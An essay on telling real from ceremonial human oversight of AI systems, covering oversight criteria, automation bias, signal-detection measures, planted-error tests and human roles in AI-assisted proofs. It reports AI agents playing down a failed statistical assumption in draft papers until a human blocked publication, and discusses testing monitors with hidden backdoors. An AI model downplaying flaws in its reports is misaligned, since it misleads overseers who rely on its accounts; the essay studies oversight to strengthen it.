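# Keeping human contributions real rather than ceremonial in AI-assisted research and governance

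## What makes a human contribution real or ceremonial?

AI systems now draft reports, analyse data and settle open problems in mathematics. In most of this work, people still pose the question, check the draft, approve the decision or sign the result, often because a law, a journal or an employer requires it. Some of these contributions do what they are supposed to do, while others are formalities. Scholars in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science have written about the difference, mostly as a question of "human oversight", the supervision of an automated system by people who can step in.

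Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to write a report on the safety of a pesticide. Two officials approve the report, and the file records both approvals in the same way. One official is a toxicologist who has three days to review the report, the underlying data, and the authority to send the report back, which she would do if she found a fault. The other knows no toxicology, receives the report an hour before publication along with thirty others, and knows the agency will publish it regardless of what he does.

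*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective human oversight, and the toxicologist meets them all. She has causal power because she can act to avert the harm. She has epistemic access because she knows enough to tell when and how to act. She has self-control, meaning she can choose an action and carry it through, which a person dulled by hours of uneventful watching may be unable to do. She has fitting intentions because she wants to avert the harm. Her colleague lacks at least the power and the knowledge. His approval is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work.

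The toxicologist's signature may change nothing either. If the report is sound, it goes out exactly as the machine wrote it. Her contribution is real because she would have changed or stopped a faulty report, but a file of signatures does not record what she would have done. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) likewise note in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when an organisation's reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial.

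The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, produce plans and actions faster than their users can review them. They also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue". Yet regulators rely on these users as a safeguard.

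### Four purposes

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by the risk it averts, but grant that other goals would call for other measures. Whether a contribution is real or ceremonial therefore depends on whether it serves the purpose people claim for it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers who add a person to an automated process rarely state what the person is for, so nobody can judge whether adding the person worked. The three law professors list nine roles a person might play, from correcting errors to preserving jobs. Most of these roles fall under four purposes.

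The most common claim is that a person improves the result by catching mistakes, fitting a general recommendation to an unusual case, or taking over when the machine breaks down. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system, MIDAS, that accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were wrong. The reviewers seem to have helped a great deal, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Their review was still a poor check, because it let through so many false accusations.

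People also take part to provide accountability and legitimacy, because someone should give reasons, hear objections and answer for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person can fairly bear this responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. After confusion over touchscreen steering controls led to the collision of the destroyer USS McCain, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, rather than blaming the people who had built or bought the controls. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

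A third purpose is to preserve skill, so a person does some or all of the work to ensure that somebody can still do it when the machine fails, or can judge the machine's output competently. The list of nine roles has no separate entry for this, although the emergency backstop role depends on it.

The last purpose is to benefit the person who does the work, through income, standing among colleagues and the satisfaction of being useful. Crootof and colleagues describe "warm body" roles, which exist to preserve jobs and which a person can fill just by being present. They warn that protecting doctors' jobs does not help patients if the protected doctors injure more of them. Make-work is similar to a warm body role. It is a task that someone creates or keeps for the sake of the person doing it, and nobody needs its product. Make-work is ceremonial when a manager presents it as a quality check.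 If an employer openly offers it for the worker's benefit, the test is whether the worker does benefit.

The same task can be a real contribution for one purpose and ceremonial for another. A doctoral student who spends a month proving a theorem that an AI system proved last year may add nothing to mathematics but get excellent training. If a regulator wants to slow down high-frequency trading, a rule that a person must approve each trade will do so even if the person approves without thinking. Such approvals would still be worthless as judgements on the trades.

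In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on responsibility for a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The paper concludes that overseers need understanding and real influence if their job is to prevent ethically bad outcomes, but may need less of both if the aim is only better performance. A person who supplies one missing number can improve a forecast without being in a position to take responsibility for it.

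### In the loop and on the loop

The two most common terms for these roles are *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. With a human in the loop, a process cannot finish without a person's act, such as an approval. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Writers have used both terms loosely, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to define them by the person's causal role. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, which means there is no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop has a corrective role, which means they stand outside a process that would reach a decision anyway but can stop or change it. The paper compares the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

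Two adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation, published in 2000, show the difference between a real and a ceremonial contribution. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. On the scale this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has. If the person falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

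A human act can be necessary to a decision and still be ceremonial. Suppose the agency changes its software so that no report goes out until the second official presses "approve". His act is now necessary, so he is in the loop on the causal definition, but he approves sound and faulty reports alike. Baum and Laux deny that such a person is an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They admit that nobody has settled how much reduction counts as substantial. On their view, a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than someone in the loop who approves perfunctorily.

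A person in a corrective role can act without watching the system in real time. An auditor who reads the logs each week cannot undo last week's decisions but can change later ones, and a person can also set limits before the system runs. A driver has no time to overrule a car's emergency braking but may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. The same driver may have a constitutive role in choosing the destination while also having a corrective role in supervising the automatic driving. Baum and Laux see a danger in combining these roles, because a person who helps run a process may be too involved to judge it impartially.

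Distance can also shrink through long use. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override it, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system she is checking.

### Names for empty roles

Criticism of token human involvement predates current AI systems. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguished between whether a person is in the loop and whether one appears to be. It used the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where the public sees meaningful human involvement but there is none. A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives only as decoration, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. Two papers from 2026 have added new terms.

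The word "humanwashing" comes from *Humanwashing* by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), who modelled it on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. It means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system look as good as possible while leaving out awkward facts about it. They would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems altogether. In robotics, a signal travels from sensor to controller to motor and back, and a human supervisor can sit somewhere on that path, but a decision to refuse someone a loan does not normally travel back to where its data came from. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. The causal definitions of Baum and Laux partly fix the vagueness, but a vendor can still advertise a human checkpoint that lets everything through.

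Kasneci and Kasneci call oversight "fictional" when it looks like human supervision but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because review can gradually turn into confirmation under work pressure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

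Humanwashing is a fault in what people write about a system, while fictional oversight is a fault in how an organisation runs one. A company that describes its system honestly but has exhausted reviewers has only the second problem. Both terms are narrower than "ceremonial" because they concern people whose job is to guard against the machine's errors, and exclude work that someone does for practice or for their own good. Neither paper measures how common the fault it describes is.

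### How a capable reviewer becomes an empty one

Few people set out to be a formality. Psychologists and physicians have described three ways of sliding into it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine fails to flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which attributes both errors to using the machine's cues in place of one's own search for information. A toxicologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a damning study of a chemical because the AI system did not flag it, and an error of commission if she drops a correct doubt because the system rates the chemical safe.

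Automation complacency is checking a machine less when it has usually been right. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale to measure how prone people are to it, definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Both experts and novices show it. It is more likely with highly reliable machines, which are the ones people most want to use. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

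Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a doctor who trains with AI never forms the skill, and from "mis-skilling", where the AI's errors become part of how the doctor reasons.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how these problems make one another worse. It is about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates whatever he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which amount to watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

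Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice when they take over. They will probably have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

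Taking over from an automated system also requires knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. They also need a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an operator responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

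Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore has to be automated with alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. One traditional remedy was to make the operator keep a written log. Such a log is ceremonial as a way of securing attention because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

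The last difficulty Bainbridge describes is that the owners install a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is deciding well. He cannot follow its calculations in real time. If his own judgement was not good enough for the task, he has no sound basis for accepting one decision and rejecting another. She called this monitoring an impossible task. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training people.

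Only part of this applies to someone reviewing an AI-written report. The reviewer often has hours where the plant operator had seconds, and she may be able to test a claim by a different route from the one the machine took, so the task Bainbridge considered impossible may be laborious for her rather than impossible. The point about practice applies almost unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them, though they describe much of the evidence as still emerging. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. The manual period is useful because it gives operators practice, even though the automatic controller could have done the same work just as well.

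## How can one test whether a person's part changes anything?

To find out whether a toxicologist's review makes a difference, someone has to compare what happens with it to what would have happened without it.

### Taking the person out

The most direct comparison is a removal test, in which an organisation randomly assigns similar cases to two groups, runs the process as usual for one and leaves the person out for the other. Auditors then grade the final results without knowing which group each came from. Random assignment avoids the problem with the Michigan fraud accusations, where the cases that reached a person may already have differed from the rest.

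Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran a test of this kind on AI-assisted social science. Their AI agents proposed a research question, chose a method, analysed a large data set such as a Chinese health survey, and drafted a paper. A person had to approve the question, the method and the publication. This system produced a critical failure in 16 per cent of runs, against 72 per cent for a version with no human approvals. But the version without approvals also let the AI write its own statistical code, while the other used fixed code, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the approvals alone.

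A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 runs in each condition. With fixed code, 4 runs failed when people had to approve them and 7 failed when no approval was required. With AI-written code, the figures were 9 and 14. Human approval seems to have helped in both cases, but with so few runs, either difference could be due to chance.

The scoring also favoured the people. Zhu and colleagues counted a refusal to publish a flawed study as a success, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad studies out of print. But a gatekeeper who found a fatal flaw in every study would have had a failure rate of zero without publishing anything. Graders could also tell which version of the system had produced a record if it ended with a person's refusal, so they cannot have been fully blind.

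It is better to measure how often the person changes the outcome separately from how often the change improves it. An editor who alters 20 of 100 AI-written summaries, improving ten and worsening ten, has plenty of influence but on average does no good. Another editor who alters only two contributes more if each change removes a dangerous error.

Leaving out a human check on live decisions may be illegal or dangerous. Where the person reviews a finished draft, an easier test is to keep the machine's draft and have auditors compare it with the approved version, without knowing which is which. This misses anything the person did earlier, such as choosing the question. It also reveals little if the machine's drafts contained no faults.

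### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch many faults by being good at recognising them, or just by objecting a lot. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two, starting from the hit rate (the share of faulty items the reviewer objects to) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items they object to).

The theory assumes that each item makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Suspicion follows a bell curve across sound items, and a second bell curve of the same width but with a higher centre across faulty ones. The reviewer's sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold, *t*, measured from the centre of the curve for sound items.

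Let *z* be the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then *z*(false-alarm rate) equals −*t*, and *z*(hit rate) equals d′ − *t*. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer who cannot tell faulty work from sound work has a d′ of zero, however often he objects. In an example from Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reviewers with a d′ of about 1.6 catch 50 per cent of errors if they tolerate false alarms on 5 per cent of sound items. If they lower their threshold for objecting and tolerate false alarms on 20 per cent, they catch 79 per cent of errors, though they are no better at recognising them.

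Now suppose that 1 per cent of an AI system's work is faulty, and that two people each review 10,000 items.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged, out of 100 | 72 | 2 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged, out of 9,900 | 99 | 99 |
| Share of all items approved | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Faulty items approved | 28 | 98 |
| Share of objections that were right | 42% | 2% |

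Reviewer A is very good and reviewer B is close to useless, yet their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, because faults are so rare that catching most of them hardly changes the rate. A third reviewer who rejected 171 items at random would match A's approval rate exactly but catch only about two faults. Approval rates alone cannot show whether a review is a formality, so field data on approvals are weak evidence unless somebody has also checked the items.

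The same measure can separate a person's part from a machine's. In the model that Gan and Gan use, if a person and an automated checker draw on independent evidence, the squares of their sensitivities add up to the square of the team's. In one of their illustrations, the people have a d′ of 1.65 and the checker 2.5, so together they reach 2.99. With false alarms on 5 per cent of sound items, the checker alone would catch about 80 per cent of errors and the team 91 per cent, so the people add about 11 percentage points. If a real team scores no better than its checker alone, the person adds nothing to detection. If it scores below the model's prediction, the person and the checker may be relying on the same evidence, or the person may be deferring to the checker.

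### Planting errors on purpose

All this requires knowing which items are faulty. An organisation could recheck a sample of what its reviewers approved, but a sample of 500 would on average contain one or two faults for reviewer A and five for reviewer B, and chance could easily hide the difference. The auditors may also miss what the reviewers missed. Seeded errors avoid both problems because the tester knows where they are and can plant as many as the test needs. Software testers have long planted faults in code, and the operators of nuclear reactors practise on simulated emergencies.

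The best-studied case is airport security. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1 to 4 per cent of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake. The system records hits and misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

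In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to test whether screeners' scores predict how well they find real objects. The airport also ran covert tests in which recruits tried to smuggle real prohibited items through, and the screeners found 79 per cent of those items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. Earlier evidence had been mixed, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

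So seeding works, at least for ranking screeners. It is worse at estimating how many real threats they would find, because screeners detected a larger share of the fakes than of the real items in the covert tests.

One likely reason is that some of the projected threats look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The screeners judged 65 per cent of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those projected into bags.

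A later experiment suggests that the visual flaws have a limited effect on the results. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search the same images and found that threats lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The estimate covers flaws that screeners could name, and they may respond to others without noticing.

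Screeners may also learn to recognise the test images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over the four years until it passed 90 per cent. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the fake images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. They advise replacing more of the easy images as the average approaches 90 per cent, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

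The cabin-baggage system also cannot measure false alarms, because a screener who stops a bag with no fake in it may have found a real bottle of water over the limit. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that individual screeners raised such alarms on 0 to 19 per cent of bags. A high hit rate may therefore reflect a low threshold for stopping bags. Screeners of checked baggage never see the real bag, so their systems can show whole stored images of bags, including harmless ones, which allows d′ to be calculated.

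### Seeds in research and AI review

Planting a test error in an AI-written report is harder than planting a test item in a suitcase, because the tester has to invent a mistake that the AI might plausibly make. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of published machine-learning experiments to test AI models, also has people check these flaws. Reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and pick the one they think is sounder. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is fair and consequential. This check removes planted flaws that are not really errors, but it cannot show that the rest are typical.

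The score depends on which kinds of errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 of the errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake, so a test with more deletions would have produced lower scores. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we can't tell how much of the best system's score came from skill and how much from flagging problems too readily.

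In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of a system of three AI agents that grades videos of teaching. They caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They too found omissions harder to spot, catching 40 per cent of the cases where the system missed something that was there, compared with 51 per cent of those where it reported something that was not.

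AI companies could use the same method on themselves. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automated monitors now do most of the reviewing of AI agents' work in these companies' own research, and pass possible problems to people. Nobody has published a test of those people. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. That share would be a good measure of the whole arrangement but a poor measure of the human part, because excellent monitors could keep it low without any people. To measure the people, a company would also have to count the flaws that got past the monitors and how many of those a person stopped.

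### How many seeds, and how much deception?

A few seeds are not enough to judge one person. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues, whose seeds were fake threats, found that reliability grew with the number of seeds as a standard formula predicts: if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

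In the first half-year of their data, 93 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which they consider ideal when a score affects someone's job, required 357. By the last half-year, when most screeners scored close to the maximum, reaching 0.9 would have required 728, more than any screener had seen.

An official who reviews thirty reports a month, 3 per cent of them seeded, meets about one seed a month and would need about nine years to reach a hundred. For work like this, it makes more sense to pool many reviewers' results and judge the arrangement rather than the individual. Even pooled tests reliably detect only large differences. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measure a d′ of 1.65 with a standard error of about 0.25. Such a test would easily distinguish reviewer A from reviewer B, but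 would not reliably detect a fall from 1.65 to 1.5. Using 400 sound cases cuts the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and estimating their rate takes many sound cases.

Planting more seeds gives a quicker answer but can change the behaviour under test. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes simulated video surveillance in which people missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25 per cent when threats were more frequent. Airports keep planting fake threats partly to keep screeners alert. But an organisation that seeds heavily for a week and then stops will have tested its reviewers when they were more alert than usual.

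Seeding also involves deceiving colleagues. Airports limit the deception by telling screeners that the system is running and revealing each fake within moments. An agency that plants a false toxicity figure in a pesticide report would need someone outside the review to keep a list of the seeds and remove them before publication. Otherwise the test could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns from feedback that a bag contains no fake may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat, which is one reason they want airports to keep running covert tests.

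### Other signs of a working review

Most organisations will not run removal tests or plant errors, so they must rely on weaker signs. Kasneci and Kasneci propose several, including review time, the quality of overrides (decisions to reject or change what the AI produced) and how often reviewers pass a case to someone senior, but they have not tested how well these signs work.

The time available for a review is useful mainly for ruling out a real contribution. An official who receives thirty reports an hour before publication has two minutes for each, so no further test is needed. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer did contribute, as Bainbridge's example of the operators' log shows.

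The quality of overrides is more informative. In the example above, 42 per cent of reviewer A's objections were right and only 2 per cent of reviewer B's, so an auditor who examined each reviewer's objections would soon see the difference. The auditor should not know whether the person or the AI proposed each version. This check takes little work because there are few objections to examine, but it cannot reveal the errors a reviewer let through.

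Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that reviewers justify decisions in their own words. A reason that cites a detail found in the underlying data but not in the AI's summary is some evidence that the reviewer looked at the data. This evidence is weaker than it used to be, because the reviewer can have another AI write the reason.

A judgement that the person records before seeing the AI's is harder to fake. It lets the organisation compare what the person first thought, what the AI produced and the person's final judgement. The comparison shows whether the person had a view at all, and whether the AI moved them in the right direction. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 21 per cent of their own ratings on outputs with planted errors, but the error misled them in only about one in six of those revisions. The method takes time, and it works only where a person can do the task unaided. It also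 does not guarantee independence in someone who, like the intensive-care clinician, has worked with the system for a long time.

Finally, one can ask whether an objection has ever stopped anything. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe, AI agents were studying whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme reduced inflammation. Their method assumed that the insured and uninsured groups had followed the same trend before the scheme began, but a statistical check showed that they had not. The agents played this down in early drafts. The human researcher refused to approve publication, and the study stopped there.

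One such case proves that the power to refuse exists, but not that people use it well. A record with no refusals is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Gaube and colleagues treat noticing a problem and being able to intervene as separate requirements, and a test can cover both if it tracks a planted error through to the final outcome. If the toxicologist flags the false figure but the agency's software publishes the report anyway, her review is ceremonial despite her excellent d′.

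### Accountability, skill and meaning

These tests work well for checking whether a person improves the result, but less well for other purposes. Someone whose benefits an agency has cut off may want an official to hear her objections and explain the decision, even if every decision would be the same without the official. A removal test would find that the official contributes nothing. Testing can establish whether officials have the knowledge and power that would make it fair to hold them responsible, but not whether they give honest reasons or whether anyone does hold them responsible.

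Retained skill is easier to measure, because reviewers can take a test of d′ without the AI's help. The value of work to the person doing it does not appear in the product. A removal test would find that the doctoral student's proof made no difference to mathematics. To find out whether her month was well spent, one would have to compare her with students who did not do the work, both in what they can do afterwards and in how they feel about it.

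## What do people still contribute to research that AI can do?

Mathematics is the clearest case because a computer can check a finished proof. Once a proof has been checked, people can argue about who did what without also arguing about whether the result is right. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

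### Two proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. It implies the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

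Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. The proof derives from Stepanov's method for an easier version of the problem, which uses functions that have the same zero many times over. This repetition, called multiplicity, has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he had the pair work on combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided them to a full-scale setting that resembled it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. For a sum over primes of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expects will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

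It is hard to say exactly where Alpöge's part ended. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of using the chain at all. But the passage Mowshowitz quotes credits Claude only with the chain's length, and says the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to consider such chains. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

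Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician had to guide it throughout. Alpöge's account supports the claim that he had to guide it. Testing whether AI could have found the proof alone would require repeating the project without him, and nobody has published an attempt to do that.

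People contributed less to the next famous result. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. In finite dimensions, the answer is yes. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" which proves that in infinite dimensions the answer is no. The proof builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then derives a contradiction from the assumption that it has such a subspace.

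Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) summarises the closing note of the invariant subspace paper, which describes who did what. An internal Claude model obtained the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier question. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks apart, whereas Claude joined copies of a single block with small perturbations. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. On this account, people contributed only after the proof was found, apart from whatever they did to set the model to work.

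This shows that a model can now solve a famous problem without expert guidance. It doesn't refute Marcus, since a model that can solve one problem alone may still need help with another.

### How mathematicians reacted

Many mathematicians had drawn their conclusions before either proof appeared. In September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the response of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Aaronson leaves room for other reasons to prove theorems, but he has given up on the one most mathematicians would have named first.

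In the same month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, signed a letter asking its president to declare an AI "emergency". Another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter. The society held a meeting on 29 October, which was standing room only, with about 300 people present and 700 online (Luckhurst, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, 2026). Ben Green, one of the two conveners, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

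The society's own summary, quoted in Number 10's *Royal Society Report* (2026), records a range of views without reaching a verdict. Speakers discussed using AI to find and check proofs, why human understanding still matters, and what should happen to publishing, recognition and the careers of young researchers. These are different worries, and asking which parts of research AI is taking over helps show which of them are justified.

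### Choosing and framing the question

People still choose most of the problems. They had formulated or selected every problem covered in an October 2026 survey of AI's role in information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data. Pagel likewise describes the human mathematician as framing the question and steering the work.

That shows who has been choosing research questions, but not whether AI could choose them as well as people do. Few people have let AI try. The social-science agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did propose their own research questions, but a person had to approve them.

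Choosing a problem can also be a very small contribution. The Riemann hypothesis had been on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of million-dollar prize problems since 2000, so nobody needed insight to see that it was worth solving. Thinking of a good question that nobody has asked takes far more. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to help with that as well, by enlarging the space in which people can ask new questions. This is a forecast, and Etingof has disclosed that he consults part-time for Anthropic.

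Framing a question means choosing the terms in which to look for the answer. Alpöge's clearest contribution was to frame the question by picking the toy version and then the setting that resembled it. But Claude also did some framing when it changed how the blocks fit together in OpenAI's construction, which turned a method for an easier question into a solution to the harder one.

The most ambitious kind of framing is inventing new concepts. McBurnett quotes an old saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest write definitions. Alpöge thinks the proof is so long because mathematicians still lack the right concepts. His archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, so people will have to search it for any good concepts Claude may have invented. There is little evidence so far on whether AI writes definitions that people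 want to use.

### Judging what is promising

Researchers spend much of their time deciding which possible next step is worth the effort. They often call this taste, and many people suggest it is the part of research that will stay human.

The best evidence that AI can outperform experts at designing experiments and drawing conclusions comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Measured against the best expert attempt on each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

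In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported a quite different result. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

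The two findings are compatible because an agent may be very good at choosing the next experiment within a task and still fail to have the idea that makes a new method work. Epoch AI's test is closer to what people usually mean by a discovery, but it is a single test with one target method, and newer models have since replaced the two that failed. The invariant subspace proof shows that a model can sometimes have the decisive idea, at least in a field where it can check its work as it goes.

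In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed unaided 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. People still had to help with or redo the rest, even at a company with a strong incentive to hand work over. The October success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The figures understate progress if researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

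Within a large project, agents already make many of the judgements about which lines of work are promising. Pagel describes systems in which some agents supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. The person decides whether the whole project is worth continuing, a decision that comes up much less often but may matter more.

### Checking

In 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that they had solved the invariant subspace problem. Within days a gap in their argument came to light, and they withdrew the paper when they could not close it. Mathematicians then relied solely on specialists reading each other's work to catch such errors.

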